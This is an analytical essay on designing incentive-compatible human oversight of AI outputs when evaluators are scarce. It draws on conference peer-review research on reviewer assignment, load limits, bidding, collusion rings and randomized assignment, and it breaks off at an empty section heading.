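# Incentive-compatible human oversight of AI when evaluators are scarce and outputs abundant

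## Why are there too few evaluators, and what would incentive-compatible oversight require?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means people judging what AI systems produce or propose to do. An output can be a research paper, a software change, a report of a software flaw, an image label, or an action that an AI agent proposes to take. The people who judge these outputs are overseers, one kind of evaluator. An evaluator is anyone whose job is to judge a piece of work, including a scientist who reviews a colleague's paper. Oversight fails if there are more outputs than evaluators can read, and also, less visibly, if evaluators have time to read them but no incentive to do so.

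Large computer science conferences have faced both problems for years. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, so organisers have to decide on thousands of full papers by a fixed date. They rely on peer review, in which several other researchers read each paper and recommend accepting or rejecting it. Organisers have had to ration these reviewers and deal with those who skim papers or do favours for friends. This has led to a set of rules (workload limits, lotteries, spot checks, penalties) and research on how well they work. Much of that research belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics about writing rules under which people who follow their own interests still bring about what the rule-maker wants. These rules and studies are a reasonable starting point for anyone organising people to check AI outputs.

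### How short is the supply?

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which describes an experiment on reviewers' use of AI at ICML, reports that the 2026 conference had 17,886 reviewers and 1,728 area chairs, the senior volunteers who each supervise the reviewers of a set of papers and recommend decisions. A separate pool handled 743 papers that argued a position about the field. In the main track, 17,310 reviewers wrote 90,822 reviews for 23,918 papers, or about 5.2 reviews per reviewer and 3.8 per paper.

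If a careful review takes three hours (a guess, to give a sense of scale), the main track took some 270,000 hours of expert reading, well over a hundred working years, between the submission deadline on January 28 and the decisions on April 30.

Evaluators are scarce in experience as well as in number. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had nearly 29,000 submissions, about double the year before, and that its committee tripled to 28,000 people. So conferences can find more reviewers when they must. ICML, whose submissions had 76,159 authors, roughly three per paper, required qualified authors to serve as reviewers, an arrangement known as reciprocal reviewing. Experienced reviewers are harder to recruit. According to Verma, graduate students, postdoctoral researchers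 and junior professors already do much of the reviewing, and almost none of them are paid for it.

Reviewers also gain little in other ways. *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) compares their attention to a common pasture. Publishing earns a researcher tenure and promotion while reviewing earns almost nothing, so each researcher does best by submitting a lot and reviewing as little as possible, which depletes the attention they all rely on. This is a position paper with no measurements of its own, and plenty of people do review out of duty or curiosity. But a system that relies on duty struggles to keep up when demand nearly quadruples in three years.

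Volumes are far larger in software. On GitHub, the biggest site for hosting code, programmers propose edits to a project by opening a pull request, which somebody responsible for the project can accept, adjust or refuse. According to *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual account of activity on the site, AI agents opened 110 million pull requests in September 2026, about six times as many as in March. At that rate, agents open as many pull requests in ten minutes as ICML received papers in all of 2026. From March to September, the agents' share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40%. GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, treats the share as a minimum.

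A typical code change is much smaller than a paper, and the number of proposals does not show how many of them humans read. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In it, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those same agents wrote, and 45% named the capacity to review code as the single biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the 45% figure deserves some suspicion, though it matches what maintainers of software projects describe.

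One of them is Andrew Lamb, who works on Apache DataFusion, an open-source system for querying data. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) writes that the project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October, and that one account opened twelve in under three hours. He explains that opening a pull request used to take real work, which was evidence that the contributor cared about the project, so he felt he owed each one a proper review. With a coding agent, creating a pull request takes much less effort than reviewing it. The effort once required had limited submissions, though nobody had designed it to, and it has now largely gone.

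In one respect, the shortage is worse for AI outputs than for papers, because more outputs do not bring more evaluators. Each paper comes with authors whom the conference can draft as reviewers, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of papers, even if review quality suffers. A pull request that an agent wrote comes with perhaps one person, who typed a short instruction and may not understand the code.

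### How a large conference reviews papers

*Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) divides peer review into six stages: submission, bidding, assignment, reviewing, discussion and decision. Program chairs run all six stages, and ICML 2026 had four chairs.

Authors submit their papers by a deadline. Reviewers then look through titles and abstracts and bid on papers by stating whether they are eager, willing, neutral or unwilling to review them, or have a conflict of interest. Reviewers give up nothing by bidding, and the organisers have no way to check whether a stated interest is real. Many papers attract very few positive bids, so a single eager bid can strongly affect who reviews a paper.

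Software assigns papers to reviewers. For each reviewer-paper pair, it computes a similarity score that estimates how well the reviewer's expertise fits the paper, usually by comparing the text of the submission with the reviewer's own publications. It combines these scores with the bids and looks for the assignment with the highest total, subject to hard limits. Every paper must get its set number of reviews, no reviewer may exceed a maximum load of papers, and nobody may review a paper if they have a conflict of interest.

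Reviewers at ICML 2026 were expected to read the whole body of each paper, though not necessarily the appendices, and to provide a score from 1 to 6, a written assessment, and a rating of their own confidence. Authors and fellow reviewers of the same paper then saw the reviews, and reviewers could change their scores during the discussion. The area chair led this discussion, monitored the quality of the reviews, and wrote a meta-review with a recommendation. With 1,728 area chairs for 24,661 submissions, each handled about fourteen papers on average. In the main track, senior area chairs supervised the area chairs and reviewed borderline cases before the program chairs made the final decisions. About 27% of submissions across the conference were accepted.

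The organisers see a great deal in this process, including every bid, score and message. They do not see anyone read a paper.

### Hidden effort, and two properties of good rules

A family about to buy a house pays an inspector to look it over. The family is the principal, the party that sets the terms and wants an accurate judgement. A conference, a regulator and a company that deploys an AI agent are principals in the same sense.

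Suppose the inspector reports no serious defects. The report reads the same whether the inspector crawled through the loft or stayed in the kitchen drinking tea, and the fee is the same too. This is the problem of hidden effort, which economists call moral hazard: the principal sees the result and cannot see the work. Srinivasan and Morgenstern (2021), in *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review*, write a reviewer's payoff as the reward for each review minus the cost of the effort behind it. Writing *r* for the expected reward and *e* for the cost of effort, careful work is in the evaluator's own interest only if

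*r*(careful) − *r*(careless) > *e*(careful) − *e*(careless).

A larger fee alone therefore does not help. Doubling the inspector's fee raises both terms on the left by the same amount and leaves the difference at zero. The reward has to depend on the care taken, which is hard to arrange in peer review because there is no answer key. Disagreement among reviewers doesn't reliably show who was careless. Srinivasan and Morgenstern recount a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, which implied that only about half of the accepted papers would be accepted again if the organisers reran the whole process. With that much noise, a reviewer who disagrees with the others may have been careless, but may also be the only one who read the proof.

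Thorough reading may be less common than principals would like. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which organisers looked at 79 human reviews of work containing a deliberately inserted flaw, and only one review identified it. The reviewers who missed it may not have looked, or they may have looked but lacked the knowledge to notice it. The result doesn't show which, and a principal looking at a stack of approvals can't tell either.

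Code is a bit easier to evaluate because programs can run tests, but tests miss some problems. Lamb complains of AI-written changes that are "correct" but solve the wrong problem, or patch a symptom without fixing the cause. To catch these, someone has to think about what the project needs.

Rules are incentive-compatible if doing what the principal wants is also in each participant's own interest. For example, a parent who wants two children to share a cake equally can let one cut and the other choose. The child who cuts expects to get the smaller piece of any uneven cut, and so cuts as evenly as possible, even if the parent isn't watching and the child doesn't care about fairness.

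If the second child is polite and always takes the smaller piece, though, the cutter gains by cutting unevenly. Many incentive-compatible rules likewise make good behaviour the best choice as long as everyone else behaves well too, which game theorists call an equilibrium. Under strategyproof rules, no single participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. A standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a lamp is worth 100 euros to a buyer. Compared with bidding 100, bidding 120 changes the outcome only when the best rival bid is between 100 and 120, and then the buyer overpays. Bidding 80 changes it only when the best rival bid is between 80 and 100, and then the buyer misses a bargain. Bidding 100 is therefore never worse than either, and the buyer can see this without predicting what others will bid.

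In peer evaluation, "strategyproof" means, more narrowly, that no one can improve their own submission's result through the evaluations they give. This property is worth having, but it doesn't ensure that evaluations are careful or accurate. A conference could be perfectly strategyproof even if its reviewers tossed a coin for every paper. The guarantee also covers only individuals acting alone, so it doesn't prevent two people from agreeing to help each other.

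### Different faults behind a bad judgement

A verdict on an output can be wrong because the evaluator lacked the relevant knowledge, had a stake in the result, or did not look at the output. These causes can be indistinguishable from outside, but they need different remedies. If the evaluator lacks knowledge, the principal needs to match people to outputs better. If the evaluator has a stake, rules must cut the link between their verdicts and the results they care about. If the evaluator did not look, the principal has to make careful evaluation worth the effort, in the sense of the inequality above. Srinivasan and Morgenstern make similar distinctions among complaints about peer review, treating the shortage of reviewers, lack of effort and dishonest reports as separate problems. No incentive scheme can fix another complaint they list, that even honest and diligent experts may not agree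 on what counts as good work.

These remedies can conflict. The people who know most about a narrow topic are often the authors' rivals or friends, so assigning reviewers for maximum expertise tends to select people with a stake in the outcome. Requiring authors to review eases the shortage, but Srinivasan and Morgenstern warn that compulsion could discourage people who used to review out of public spirit, and so lower the average quality of reviews. Incentives for effort do not help evaluators who cannot understand the work. Software already faces this problem. In the survey that Kerner reports, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

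Incentive-compatible oversight would therefore have to assign each output to someone who can judge it, whose own prospects don't depend on the verdict, and who gains more by examining the output than by guessing. It would also have to work with far fewer evaluator-hours than outputs. A rule that needs four careful readers for every output is of little use to someone like Lamb.

### From papers to AI outputs

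The roles in a conference translate fairly directly:

| Conference review | Oversight of AI |
|---|---|
| Paper | Output, such as a code change, a label or a proposed action |
| Author | The model that produced the output, and the operator who set it to work |
| Reviewer | Overseer |
| Area chair | Senior overseer who supervises others and handles disputed cases |
| Conference | Company, software project or regulator |
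| Acceptance | Merging the code, using the label, allowing the action |

The author's row is the most problematic. A researcher wants acceptance, fears a reputation for bad work, and spends months on a paper, all of which discourages hopeless submissions. A model may have no such wishes or fears, so penalizing it may change nothing. A penalty can affect the operator, so rules about submission probably have to apply to the operator. Even then, the deterrent is weak if each attempt takes almost no effort. Some of the accounts Lamb describes had submitted over 500 pull requests, so one more refusal can hardly have mattered to whoever ran them.

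Developers adjust many models using the preferences of human annotators, who say which of several responses is better. These annotators are overseers, and a careless one does more harm than a careless peer reviewer, because the annotator's judgement shapes the model's later outputs, while a bad review mostly hurts one paper.

Reviewers and overseers also have different stakes in the work they judge. Conference review is what Olckers and Walsh, in *Manipulation and peer mechanisms*, call a peer mechanism, in which the competitors for a prize also decide who wins it. Much of the design of conference rules is meant to deal with that conflict of interest. Overseers seldom compete with the model whose outputs they check, so some of these rules may be of little use in oversight, but overseers can have other stakes, such as a deadline that depends on approving the code. The principal also has different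 ways to influence them. ICML could punish reviewers who broke its rules by rejecting their own papers, but most overseers have no paper to reject. Many do earn a wage, which gives employers a way to reward care that conferences mostly lack.

Conference reviewing and AI oversight also differ in timing. A conference collects all its papers before assigning any, so its software can compare every reviewer with every paper at once, and the organisers know in advance how many reviews they will need. In AI oversight, code changes and requests for permission arrive all day. Whoever assigns them must commit an expert to one without knowing whether a harder one will arrive in an hour, and a backlog can grow because no deadline forces a decision. But the steady stream makes it easier for the principal to tell carelessness from bad luck, because an overseer may make hundreds of judgements in a month,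 enough to start to see a pattern, while an ICML reviewer writes only about five reviews a year.

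## How can a limited pool of evaluators be matched to a large volume of outputs?

The main track of ICML 2026 had 23,918 papers and 17,310 reviewers, or about 414 million possible pairings, and the organisers had to choose about 90,000 of them. According to *Beyond Paper-to-Paper* (2026), a paper on reviewer matching, most systems first compute similarity scores between papers and reviewers, then solve an assignment problem that takes those scores as given. Mathematicians understand the assignment problem well, but the scores are less reliable, and even an optimal assignment can't correct them.

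### Assignment as an optimisation problem

Write *S*(*p*, *r*) for the similarity score of output *p* with evaluator *r*, and let *x*(*p*, *r*) be 1 if *r* gets *p* and 0 otherwise. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, start from the classical method, which chooses the values of *x* that

maximise the sum of *S*(*p*, *r*) × *x*(*p*, *r*) over all pairs, subject to:

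- for each output *p*, the sum of *x*(*p*, *r*) over all evaluators equals *k*, the number of reviews it needs;
- for each evaluator *r*, the sum of *x*(*p*, *r*) over all outputs is at most *u*, the load cap;
- *x*(*p*, *r*) = 0 wherever the evaluator has a conflict of interest.

This is a linear programme because the goal and the limits are all simple sums, and computers can solve very large problems of this type. Under these constraints, there is always a best solution in whole numbers, so no reviewer has to be split, even though linear programmes generally allow fractions.

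A solution exists only if the evaluators have enough total capacity, meaning that the number of evaluators times *u* is at least the number of outputs times *k*. At ICML 2026, a cap of five papers per reviewer would have been too low, because the 17,310 reviewers could have written at most 86,550 reviews and the main track received 90,822.

### The worst-served output

Suppose two outputs each need one evaluator, and each evaluator can review only one. Output X changes a website's front page, which evaluator A understands perfectly and evaluator B understands fairly well. Output Y changes the site's database, which A half understands and B doesn't understand at all.

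| Similarity score | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Output X | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Output Y | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Giving X to A and Y to B scores 1.0 in total, while giving X to B and Y to A scores 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The linear programme chooses the first assignment because its total is higher, even though this sends the database change to someone who knows nothing about databases.

Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2018), in *PeerReview4All*, use a similar example with three papers to argue that maximising the total is unfair. They expect the papers that lose out to be unusual and interdisciplinary ones, which few reviewers are equipped to judge. They propose adding up the similarity scores of each paper's reviewers and making the lowest sum as high as possible. In the example, the lowest sum is 0 under the first assignment and 0.4 under the second, so Y goes to A, and the total falls by only 0.1.

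This goal is harder to achieve computationally. Even with two reviewers per paper, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The PeerReview4All algorithm therefore finds an approximate solution. It starts with no permitted pairings and adds them one at a time, from the highest score down, until every paper can have a reviewer within the load caps. In the example, it first permits X with A (1.0) and then X with B (0.5), neither of which gives Y a reviewer. Then it permits Y with A (0.4). Now B can take X and A can take Y, so the algorithm stops before permitting the worthless pairing of Y with B.

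If papers need several reviewers, the algorithm builds several candidate assignments. One secures a single good reviewer for every paper before filling the other places, another secures two, and so on. The algorithm keeps the candidate in which the worst-served paper has the highest similarity to its reviewers, fixes that paper's reviewers, and repeats the process for the remaining papers. With *k* reviewers per paper, the worst-served paper is guaranteed at least 1/*k* of the best similarity that any assignment could give it. That is only a quarter with four reviewers, but the guarantee holds for any set of similarity scores.

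Protecting the worst-served output makes sense if every output deserves a competent reader, as every author would say of their own paper. It is less clear that every AI output does. If X handles customers' payments and Y corrects a spelling mistake in a comment, the principal should want A to check X. Neither objective accounts for how much damage a mistake would do. The principal can multiply each score by a weight for the stakes, but someone has to set that weight before anyone has read the output.

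### What load limits protect

Both assignments in the example are perfectly balanced, with one output per evaluator. Load balancing prevents overwork and may help evaluators read more carefully, but it doesn't prevent an output from going to an evaluator who can't judge it. It can even cause this, since without the cap A would take both outputs, for a total of 1.4, and B would take none.

Still, some limit is necessary, since otherwise the best reviewers could receive hundreds of papers. In *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences*, Leyton-Brown, Mausam and colleagues (2022) describe a more flexible limit, which they used when organising the 2021 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Ordinary reviewers had a hard cap of three papers in the first phase of reviewing. For the senior members who supervised them, the software subtracted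 0.05 from the match score (where a perfect match was 1) for each paper beyond the eighth, another 0.05 for each beyond the twelfth, and so on, up to a maximum of 24 papers. A senior member's 21st paper therefore had to suit them better by at least 0.2 than it suited a colleague with only a few papers. This rule let specialists exceed the normal load, but not people who were only slightly better matched than the alternatives.

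A cap also doesn't ensure that everyone gets work. Many of AAAI's reviewers were assigned no papers, so an organisation can have overloaded specialists and idle generalists at the same time.

### Estimating who can judge what

*The Toronto Paper Matching System* (Charlin and Zemel, 2013) describes software built for the 2010 NeurIPS conference and then adopted by the main machine learning and computer vision conferences. Organisers had a couple of days after the submission deadline to match more than a thousand papers with hundreds of reviewers, which was too much for any one person. The system combines each reviewer's past papers into one document and gives a submission a high score if its words are common in that document. Another version compares topics, which a statistical model infers from the words.

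The system could also ask reviewers to rate their own expertise. To keep the number of questions small, Charlin and Zemel first ran the matching on the text scores alone, then asked reviewers only about their proposed assignments. A reviewer who replies "I know nothing about this" prevents a poor match that the software was about to make. This approach seems well worth copying when evaluators' time is short.

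Word overlap is a crude measure of a reviewer's competence. *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) warns that scores based on text similarity can respond to irrelevant features such as notation or style. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT*, give the example of a paper that proposes a new training algorithm and tests it on standard benchmarks. An expert on the benchmarks and an expert on optimisation may both score well, although reviewing the paper mostly requires expertise in optimisation.

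To measure the errors, Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues (2023), in *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem*, asked 58 researchers to recall papers they had read in the past year and rate their own expertise in reviewing each one. They then tested how accurately several algorithms predicted which of two papers a researcher knew better. The algorithms chose wrongly 12% to 30% of the time when the researcher's expertise differed greatly between the papers, and 36% to 43% of the time when the researcher knew both well, which is not far from the 50% expected from random guessing. The second kind of mistake matters less because either paper would have been a reasonable assignment. The participants had also been encouraged to name papers that the algorithms might misjudge, so error rates may be somewhat lower for ordinary submissions.

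In a more recent method from Yang and colleagues, a language model lists three to six kinds of expertise that a paper demands, marks one or two as core, and looks for evidence of each in the reviewer's publications. A reviewer counts as suitable if they cover at least one core item and one other. Running this check on every pair would cost too much, so Yang and colleagues use its results to train a faster model. On this kind of two-way choice, averaged over three tests, the faster model was right 77.8% of the time, against 70.0% for the Toronto system's word-based method from thirteen years earlier. Two general-purpose language models asked only to score each pair were right about 60% of the time, though this may understate their ability, since a tie between two candidates would count as a failure.

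For AI outputs, the principal needs some other record of expertise. A software company could use a record of which parts of the program each engineer has written or repaired. But a one-line change to a settings file contains little text to match, and seeing what the line will break may still take deep knowledge.

### What honest bids add

A bid contains information that an evaluator's past work doesn't, such as a new interest or a dislike of some topic. Charlin and Zemel distinguish a bid, which expresses interest, from a self-rating of expertise. A reviewer may want to read about a subject because they don't know it yet.

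Conferences combine bids with text scores by rules of thumb. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) reports that the NeurIPS organisers added a text score to a subject-area matching score and multiplied the sum by a number between 0.25 and 1 that depended on the bid. The AAAI 2021 organisers instead raised a score between 0 and 1 to the power 0.25 for an "eager" bid, 1 for no bid, and 20 for "not willing". Leyton-Brown and colleagues chose this formula so that bidding could not win reviewers papers they were plainly unqualified to judge, and a score of zero does stay at zero. But an eager bid can still lift a weak match above a stronger one, since it turns 0.1 into 0.56, which beats a reviewer who scores 0.5 and did not bid.

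It is hard to tell how much weight bids deserve, because organisers see only the reviews that their own formula produced. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) used data from two events that had assigned papers partly at random. Some of the pairings that a different formula would have chosen had happened by chance, so they could estimate how well that formula would have done. At a workshop with 95 papers, which had weighted text similarity and bids equally, raising the weight on text similarity to between 75% and 90% would have assigned papers to reviewers who rated their own expertise higher. At AAAI 2022, there were signs that giving more weight to positive bids would have helped slightly.

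Together these results suggest that expertise should count for more than reviewers' bids, though bids are useful for adjusting the assignments. However, the results rely on self-rated expertise, and nobody checked whether the reviews were correct. Saveski and colleagues add that reviewers may be more willing to return if they get papers they asked for, which is important when reviewers are volunteers.

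### Running it for 20,000 papers

AAAI 2021 received more than 9,000 submissions and had nearly 10,000 reviewers. Besides matching expertise and limiting load, its organisers wanted each paper to have an experienced reviewer and reviewers from different parts of the world, and they wanted to keep past coauthors from reviewing the same paper. They made these preferences soft constraints, which add a reward or penalty to the total score and can be violated to avoid a poor match. In a later simulation on the conference's data, the soft constraints together lowered the average similarity score by only 2.04%, and the number of coauthor pairs reviewing the same paper fell from 509 under the previous year's method to 118. The computation took 52 hours instead of less than one.

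Reviewers complained about the first assignment, and the organisers had to withdraw it. The problem was that the organisers had miscalibrated the scores, rather than a fault in the optimiser.

Cui and colleagues wanted to get similar results much faster. Their algorithm, RAMP (Robust Assignment via Marginal Perturbation), keeps soft rewards and penalties but considers only the 1,000 best reviewers for each paper and the 1,000 best papers for each reviewer. With 20,000 papers and 22,000 reviewers, this cuts 440 million possible pairings to at most 42 million. RAMP also replaces the curved parts of its objective with short straight segments, which reduced the running time from about four and a half hours to 18 minutes. The final assignment involves a lottery, which *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (Xu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) recommends partly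 as a defence against manipulation.

| Simulated conference, 20,000 papers | Highest total similarity | AAAI 2021 method | RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 10 minutes | 4.8 hours | 18 minutes |
| Total similarity (best possible = 1) | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.974 |
| Regional diversity of reviewers | 0.615 | 0.916 | 0.895 |
| Pairs of past coauthors on the same paper | 163 | 0 | 21 |

RAMP loses 2.6% of total similarity but greatly increases diversity. The AAAI method does slightly better on every measure except time, though it has no lottery. This comparison used synthetic data, but RAMP showed much the same pattern on 911 real papers from a 2018 conference, losing 1.8% of similarity. These losses look small beside the errors in the similarity scores. If the best scoring method gets more than a fifth of two-way choices wrong, better scores would probably help more than a better optimiser.

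### From a yearly batch to a constant stream

These methods are therefore fast enough to use for AI outputs, but the outputs arrive one at a time. Suppose X arrives when both evaluators are free, and the software gives it to A, the better match. When Y, the database change, arrives ten minutes later, only B is left. Y again goes to someone who can't judge it, even if the principal wanted to protect the worst-served output. The total score can also be much lower than necessary. If X had scored 1.0 with A and 0.9 with B, and Y 0.9 with A and 0 with B, taking the best match on arrival would yield 1.0 when 1.8 was possible.

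One remedy is to collect outputs for an hour and assign them together. Data from AAAI give this some support. Leyton-Brown and colleagues tried assigning reviewers in four successive rounds, one reviewer per paper each time, and lost only 0.33% of the objective compared with assigning them all at once. But every round included all the papers, so no paper arrived after assignment had begun. The typical paper also had 1,446 reviewers whom the organisers counted as qualified. A software project may have only two people who understand its database, so the assignment depends much more on whether one of them is busy.

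The other remedy is to keep a specialist partly free, because delays rise steeply as a schedule fills. Suppose an evaluator can check six outputs an hour on average. If outputs arrive at random at an average of five an hour, and checking times vary randomly, the textbook queueing formula gives an average of 1/(6 − 5) = 1 hour from arrival to verdict. At 5.7 an hour, the average is 1/(6 − 5.7), or three hours and twenty minutes. At six, the backlog grows without limit. An evaluator with a full schedule will soon have a long queue and be tempted to clear it by reading faster.

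No assignment rule can give every output *k* reviews if outputs keep arriving faster than people can check them, as seems to be happening to Lamb's project. AAAI's software allowed some papers to have fewer reviews than planned, and the organisers dealt with those by hand. A principal with a permanent shortage of evaluators should be wary of allowing this, because a programme that maximises total similarity will skip the outputs that nobody understands well.

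Load caps should also reflect how long outputs take to evaluate, because a cap of ten outputs a day treats ten one-line fixes and ten rewrites of a thousand lines each as equal work. This can be done by estimating the minutes *t*(*p*) that each output needs and requiring that, for each evaluator, the sum of *t*(*p*) × *x*(*p*, *r*) stays within the minutes available. Solutions are then no longer guaranteed to be whole numbers. An evaluator with an hour to spare and two forty-minute tasks will be assigned one and a half of them, so the software has to round. Rounding does little harm if tasks are short compared with a working day.

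Estimating how many minutes each output takes to review is harder. The estimates can be based on how long people spent on similar outputs before, but if they skimmed, the estimates will be too low, the software will assign them more, and they will have to skim again. Length also distorts the similarity scores. Charlin and Zemel found that their basic word-based score favours shorter papers and that dividing by length was an acceptable fix. That fix may work less well for AI outputs, which range from one line to thousands, than for conference papers, which are all roughly the same length.

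Near-duplicates are quicker to check together, which violates another assumption, that every output is a separate task. Suppose an agent submits twelve similar changes, and an evaluator needs twenty minutes to learn the relevant code and then five minutes to check each change. One evaluator could check all twelve in 80 minutes, whereas twelve evaluators checking one each would need 300 minutes in total. A reward for assigning similar outputs to the same evaluator would fit easily among soft constraints like AAAI's. But one evaluator's misunderstanding could then let all twelve through, so it would be sensible to have someone else check one or two of them as well.

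The linear programme also gives an evaluator's fiftieth judgement of the day the same weight as the first. That is tolerable for reviewers who spread five papers over several weeks, but not for someone who approves an agent's actions all afternoon. In AAAI's 2020 algorithm, as Leyton-Brown and colleagues reconstruct it, each reviewer had five places with weights of 8, 2, 1, 1 and 1, so that everyone would get at least one paper that suited them well. A principal could adapt this by giving later places in a session lower weights to allow for tiredness, and the most important outputs would then tend to come early. Someone would first have to measure how quickly attention fades in the task.

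Finally, bids may stop reflecting evaluators' real interests once they earn a fixed fee per item. A data labeller who earns the same for a ten-second image as for a two-minute one has a strong incentive to bid for the quick images. Under AAAI's formula, a "not willing" bid cuts a score of 0.9 to 0.12, so the difficult images would go to whoever answered honestly or forgot to bid. Paying by expected minutes would remove most of this incentive if the estimates are reasonably accurate. Where they are wrong, evaluators will learn which items are overpaid long before the principal does.

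## What stops an evaluator with a stake in the outcome from steering it?

Some evaluators care about the verdict, unlike a labeller who bids for quick images just to get easier work. A reviewer may want to help a friend's paper, block a rival's, or improve the chances of their own, which competes for the same places. They can get assigned a particular paper and judge it dishonestly, or mark down whatever papers they receive so that their own looks better. Randomised assignment limits the first kind of steering, and splitting evaluators into groups prevents the second.

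### Bidding for a friend's paper

Reviewers' bids have a large effect on who reviews which paper. At AAAI 2021, 77.4% of assignments went to reviewers who had bid positively on the paper, and the organisers estimated that 79.3% of those matches might not have happened without the bid (quoted in Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2022, *Tradeoffs in Preventing Manipulation in Paper Bidding for Reviewer Assignment*). Bids may therefore have brought about roughly three in five of all assignments.

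A dishonest reviewer can use bids to get assigned a particular paper. In *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) simulated a reviewer who bid for one target paper and against all the others, using data from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. A reviewer whose past work made them the eighth-best match for the target never received it without bidding, but always received it with these bids. Even the hundredth-best match received it more than a quarter of the time with these bids.

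Some reviewers bid for a paper to reject it, which is known as torpedo reviewing. Two or three opponents of a research direction can bid for every paper in it and keep them all out. Others form collusion rings, in which reviewers who are also authors bid on and promote one another's papers. Investigators found committee members and authors who had done this at one computing conference. In an August letter to its community, AAAI (2026) reported evidence that people were arranging such deals for its 2027 conference outside the official reviewing system.

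Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CABAL*, estimated the effect of collusion by simulating a small conference with and without it. Language models reviewed 100 synthetic papers. When some of them formed rings of two or three, they received their partners' papers to review more than twice as often, and scored them about two points higher on a ten-point scale than the honest reviewers did. The higher scores are unsurprising, since Zhou and colleagues instructed the colluding models to favour those papers. The change in assignments is more informative, though it depends on the heavy weight the simulated conference gave to bids.

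Conferences have several cheap defences, and Jecmen and colleagues describe how colluders can get round each of them.

| Rule | What it blocks | How colluders get round it | Similarity lost at AAAI 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers must bid positively on several papers | Bidding for the target alone | Add bids on papers that match them too badly to be assigned | Not reported |
| No two authors may review each other's papers | Direct swaps | Form a ring of three, or return the favour at another conference | 0.01% |
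| A paper's reviewers must come from different regions | Local groups | Recruit a partner abroad | 0.85% |

AAAI calls it a 2-cycle when two authors review each other's papers. For 2027 it bans 2-cycles in which each author bid for the other's paper, penalises other 2-cycles in the matching software, and audits the reviews in any that remain. Authors who arrange a swap can have their paper rejected or be banned for several years.

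Banning 2-cycles, in which two reviewers are assigned each other's papers, has little downside but blocks less collusion than one might expect. In a simulation by Xing and Brian, the ban reduced the success rate of colluding bids from 31% to 26% for simple pairs. If only one partner is assigned the other's paper, the assignment breaks no rule, and the partner whose paper was reviewed can return the favour next time.

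### A lottery with a cap

Jecmen and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, propose a defence that doesn't depend on knowing who is colluding or why. They keep the assignment programme but treat *x*(*p*, *r*) as the probability that evaluator *r* gets output *p*. The programme then maximises the expected total similarity under the usual limits and one more:

*x*(*p*, *r*) ≤ *Q* for every output *p* and evaluator *r*.

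The organisers choose *Q*. If it is 0.5, nobody can have more than an even chance of getting any particular output, however they bid.

In the earlier example, evaluators A and B must share a front-page change X and a database change Y. A scores 1.0 on X and 0.4 on Y, while B scores 0.5 and 0. Without a lottery, A always gets X. With *Q* = 0.5, each of the four pairings must have a probability of one half, so the expected total falls from 1.0 to 0.95, which is half of 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.

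The software must then draw an actual assignment from these probabilities. It adjusts linked pairings together, because a separate coin toss for each could leave X with two evaluators and Y with none. It finds a closed loop of undecided pairings, here X–A–Y–B–X, then raises the probability of every other pairing in the loop and lowers the rest by the same amount, until at least one reaches 0 or 1. It chooses at random which pairings to raise, with odds that leave each pairing's overall probability unchanged, and repeats this until every pairing is decided. In the example, a single toss determines whether A gets X and B gets Y, or the reverse.

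The cap applies no matter what information the colluders falsify. *Tradeoffs in Preventing Manipulation* focuses on bids as the easiest thing to manipulate, but *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* shows that colluders can also exploit the text-matching scores, even at a conference without bidding. Rules about bids can't prevent this, but the cap still limits it.

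But the cap applies to each pairing separately. Suppose two colluders each have a 0.5 probability of getting the other's paper. If the draws are independent, both succeed a quarter of the time, and at least one succeeds three quarters of the time. The algorithm guarantees only the cap on each pairing, not independence. In the example with A and B, one coin decides both assignments, so two friends who wanted X and Y respectively would succeed together half the time. Draws at a large conference are probably much closer to independent.

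A larger ring can also evade the cap. If a paper needs three reviewers, six colluders who each have a 0.5 probability of being assigned to it could fill all three places every time. Jecmen and colleagues show that organisers can efficiently keep two reviewers from the same institution off the same paper, which helps if the colluders all belong to one laboratory. But finding the best lottery under arbitrary limits on pairs of reviewers is NP-hard.

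### What the lottery costs

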